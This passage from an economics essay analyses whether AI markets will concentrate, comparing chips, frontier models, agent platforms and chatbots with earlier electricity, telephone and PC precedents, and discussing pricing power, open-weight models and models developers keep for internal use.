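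As in the cloud, a company that pays two suppliers may be unable to move a given job from one to the other, and this is most likely with agents. A company that runs hundreds of agents needs a system, which Marshall calls the control plane, to control which agents exist, which files each may open and what happens when a step fails. Replacing it means setting up all those permissions again, much like moving the identity rules of a large AWS customer. In the August survey, 26% of enterprises expected a model developer to run their control plane by the end of 2026, and 33% expected to combine a developer's system with an outside one.

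Network effects, which helped Bell, are weak in AI services. ChatGPT doesn't get much better for one user when another signs up. Developers can use customer data to improve their models, but Korinek and Vipra don't consider that data the main source of better quality. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that smaller competitors can catch up if each additional piece of data adds less than the one before.

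### Developers that sell to their competitors

The AI industry most clearly lacks separation between the owners of important models and the firms that depend on them. By Menlo's estimate, sales of the frontier developers' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Sales of other companies' coding products grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion, which implies about $3.4 billion the year before. The developers' share of this market therefore rose from about 23% to 71%.

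Many of the other companies buy their models from the same developers. Suppose a developer sells a coding subscription for $100 a month. A typical subscriber uses tokens that cost the developer $40 to supply, but an outside company would pay $120 for them at list price. The developer makes $60 per subscriber, while an outside company offering the same service at the same price, using the same model, would lose $20. Microsoft's higher licence fees for rival clouds work in a similar way.

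The outside company has more options than Microsoft's rivals did. It can use a cheaper open-weight model for routine work and keep the expensive one for difficult problems. A very large customer can also bargain. Two customers provided about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to press reports cited by Patience, and Anthropic would presumably try to keep them.

AI developers can favour some customers through early access as well as price. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4 in 2023. Korinek and Vipra suggest that developers might eventually need to have the same duties as public utilities, which must offer similar customers similar terms.

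### Will competition last?

Optimists can point to frequent changes in which company leads. *Common AI Narratives are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) counts 14 changes of the top-ranked model in 12 months, among four companies. Naam estimated in March that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones, and he sees no network effects that would let one company take over. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, likewise wrote that "the leading edge of A.I. has become fiercely competitive".

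Like the substitute for the fifth module in the earlier example, open-weight models can restrain prices even for customers who never use them. Patience writes that they "don't need to win market share to set the price". Suppose a job is worth $100 to a customer when the best closed model does it and $80 when an open-weight model does it, and using the open-weight model costs $5. The closed model's owner can then charge at most $25, because the customer would gain $75 by using the open-weight model.

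The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% from early January to late November, as spending grew 8.4-fold and paid tokens grew 52-fold. Part of this fall comes from customers moving to cheaper models and from agents rereading stored text, rather than from price cuts. Ramp's average price fell by 21% in one month.

Others expect a few developers to pull ahead of the rest. The economics writer Noah Smith gives the example of computer security in *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* (Noahpinion). If attackers use the best available model to break into a bank, the bank needs one at least as good to find the weaknesses first. If an open-weight model that misses the flaw is worth $30 to the bank instead of $80, and still costs $5, the owner of the best model can charge $75 instead of $25. Smith expects the same kind of arms race in lawsuits, financial trading and fraud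 prevention.

In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, contrasts AI systems with the computers of the 1970s, which became small and cheap enough for people to own. AI systems have been growing larger and more expensive, so the few organizations that can afford them might capture all the value the systems produce. Barak worries that concentrated power could be the "default path", but he thinks people and legislators can choose a different one.

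Some of Smith's evidence is already out of date. He wrote in the spring that Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI, but Meta has since reached the frontier, and SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's businesses rose by 2.2 percentage points in October alone. His argument about arms races has held up better. Customers keep paying far more for closed models when cheaper ones are available, which suggests that they don't consider the cheaper ones good substitutes for some work. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, and most of these businesses are investor-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

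The optimists have the better case for routine work in late 2026, but a few developers already have considerable pricing power for work where second best is nearly worthless. That power is limited mostly by their competition with one another.

### Copies and cheaper rewriting

In some respects AI should be harder to monopolize than the earlier technologies. Anyone with enough storage can copy a published model, which was not possible with Insull's wires or Bell's exchanges. The developer can stop releasing new versions, but it can't recall the copies people already have. In October Meta published a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two high-end desktop computers, according to Patience. A business that owns such a copy has some of the independence of the Chicago hotel with a generator in its basement.

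The hotel's generator became a poor choice because central stations kept getting cheaper. An open-weight model doesn't get worse, but it falls behind if nobody publishes a better one, and publishing is a business decision. Korinek and Vipra suggest that Meta first gave its models away partly because they weren't good enough to sell. Meta now sells its best model and gives away a weaker one. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, and they could start charging too. Existing open-weight models limit how badly a closed developer can treat its customers today, but any such limit in five years depends on models that haven't been funded yet.

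AI can also weaken the advantages of older software companies by cutting the cost of switching. In the earlier Windows example, a developer could earn $1 million by adapting its application to a rival operating system, but the work would have cost $1.5 million. If AI agents did three-quarters of the work at negligible cost, the total would fall to $375,000 and the developer would gain $625,000. Many developers would then adapt their programs without any subsidy from the rival. AI can likewise cut the cost of moving a company's agents from one developer's platform to another's, though the company would still be bound by any contract it had signed.

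### Faster research and models kept inside

Other differences from the precedents favour concentration. AI developers use their models to build the next ones, whereas a power station doesn't help its owner invent a better turbine. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. If one developer's model triples the speed of its research while a rival's doubles it, then after a year the leader has made three years of progress at the old pace and the rival two. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much of the company's research AI performs.

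Naam wrote in March that no company had shown it could turn a lead into faster progress. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's research accelerated over the past year and that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's contribution below 50%, because the company also gave its researchers more computing power. He uses a formula in which the pace of progress depends on both:

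progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

If AI lets researchers do four times as much work, progress speeds up about 2.1 times with the same amount of computing, and four times if computing also quadruples. On this account, a good model helps most when its owner can also run many more experiments, so a small laboratory with the same model would gain less.

Using AI to speed up AI research widens a company's lead only if the company has a model that its rivals can't get. Intel's engineers used computers to design chips, but AMD could buy computers too. Similarly, if every AI developer can use equally good models, all of them speed up.

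That is already partly the case. Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell, according to more than two dozen sources interviewed for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train more of them at all. The companies could sell a model's results, for example in science or mathematics, without giving outsiders access to the model.

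OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The employees' reasons are about safety rather than profit, and some of them fear that executives will release too much. But when a company withholds a model, even for good reasons, nobody else can use it, while the company can use it for research or to build products that compete with its customers' products.

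The earlier technologies offer no close parallel to a company withholding a model from sale. An electricity company had no reason to generate power and not sell it, and Microsoft sold Windows to nearly everyone. General Electric did agree not to sell its machinery to Insull's competitors in Chicago, but Insull could buy it. The figures from OpenRouter, Menlo and Ramp would miss a company's control over a model that isn't for sale, because such a model has no market share. Price competition from open-weight models wouldn't weaken that control either. The usual remedy for a bottleneck, a duty to serve everyone on equal terms, could force a company to release a model that it considers dangerous.

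### Which precedent fits each layer

Different layers of the AI industry resemble different precedents. The table rates each layer on five of the six conditions from the earlier comparison. It omits the sixth, connection between networks, which hardly matters in AI so far. "Yes" means the condition favours many suppliers.

| Layer | Scale runs out early | Open interface | Easy exit | Cheap multi-homing | Separation | Closest precedent |
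|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | PC processors |
| Data centres | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Cloud infrastructure |
| Frontier models | No | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | No | Electricity generation |
| Hosting of open-weight models | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | PC assembly |
| Agent platforms | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | PC operating systems and cloud platforms |
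| Consumer chatbots | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No | Web search |
| Specialist applications | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | No | PC applications |

Nvidia's position is like Intel's in the 1990s. Much AI software depends on Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, as PC programs depended on Intel's instruction set. But Nvidia's largest customers design their own chips, which no PC maker could afford to do.

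Frontier models resemble power stations in their cost structure, but their owners don't control anything like the wires in the street. Insull's customers could buy from a distant rival only if it had a cable to their building, whereas a business can reach any model over the internet. A closer precedent is electricity generation after regulators opened the transmission lines, when several large producers could compete for the same customers. Even then, producers could charge very high prices during hours when buyers needed every producer, and the owner of the best model can do the same when no other model can do the job.

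The companies that host open-weight models most resemble the makers of PC clones. They offer much the same product, so they compete on price and speed, and they depend on the models' developers for new models to sell. Consumer chatbots are more like search engines, which people can switch in seconds but usually don't. A developer that pays to be the default assistant on a phone could benefit from that habit, as Google did.

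The telephone is the weakest precedent for AI services because the value of a model depends little on who else uses it. The precedent could fit better if companies' agents routinely had to deal with one another and some platforms refused to connect.

Agent platforms are the hardest layer to predict. A platform that holds a company's permissions, records and working methods could become as hard to leave as Windows or AWS, even if the company can choose among many models to run on it. No supplier has that position yet. In the surveys Marshall describes, Microsoft led in April and May, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August, although some of those changes probably reflect differences in who answered.
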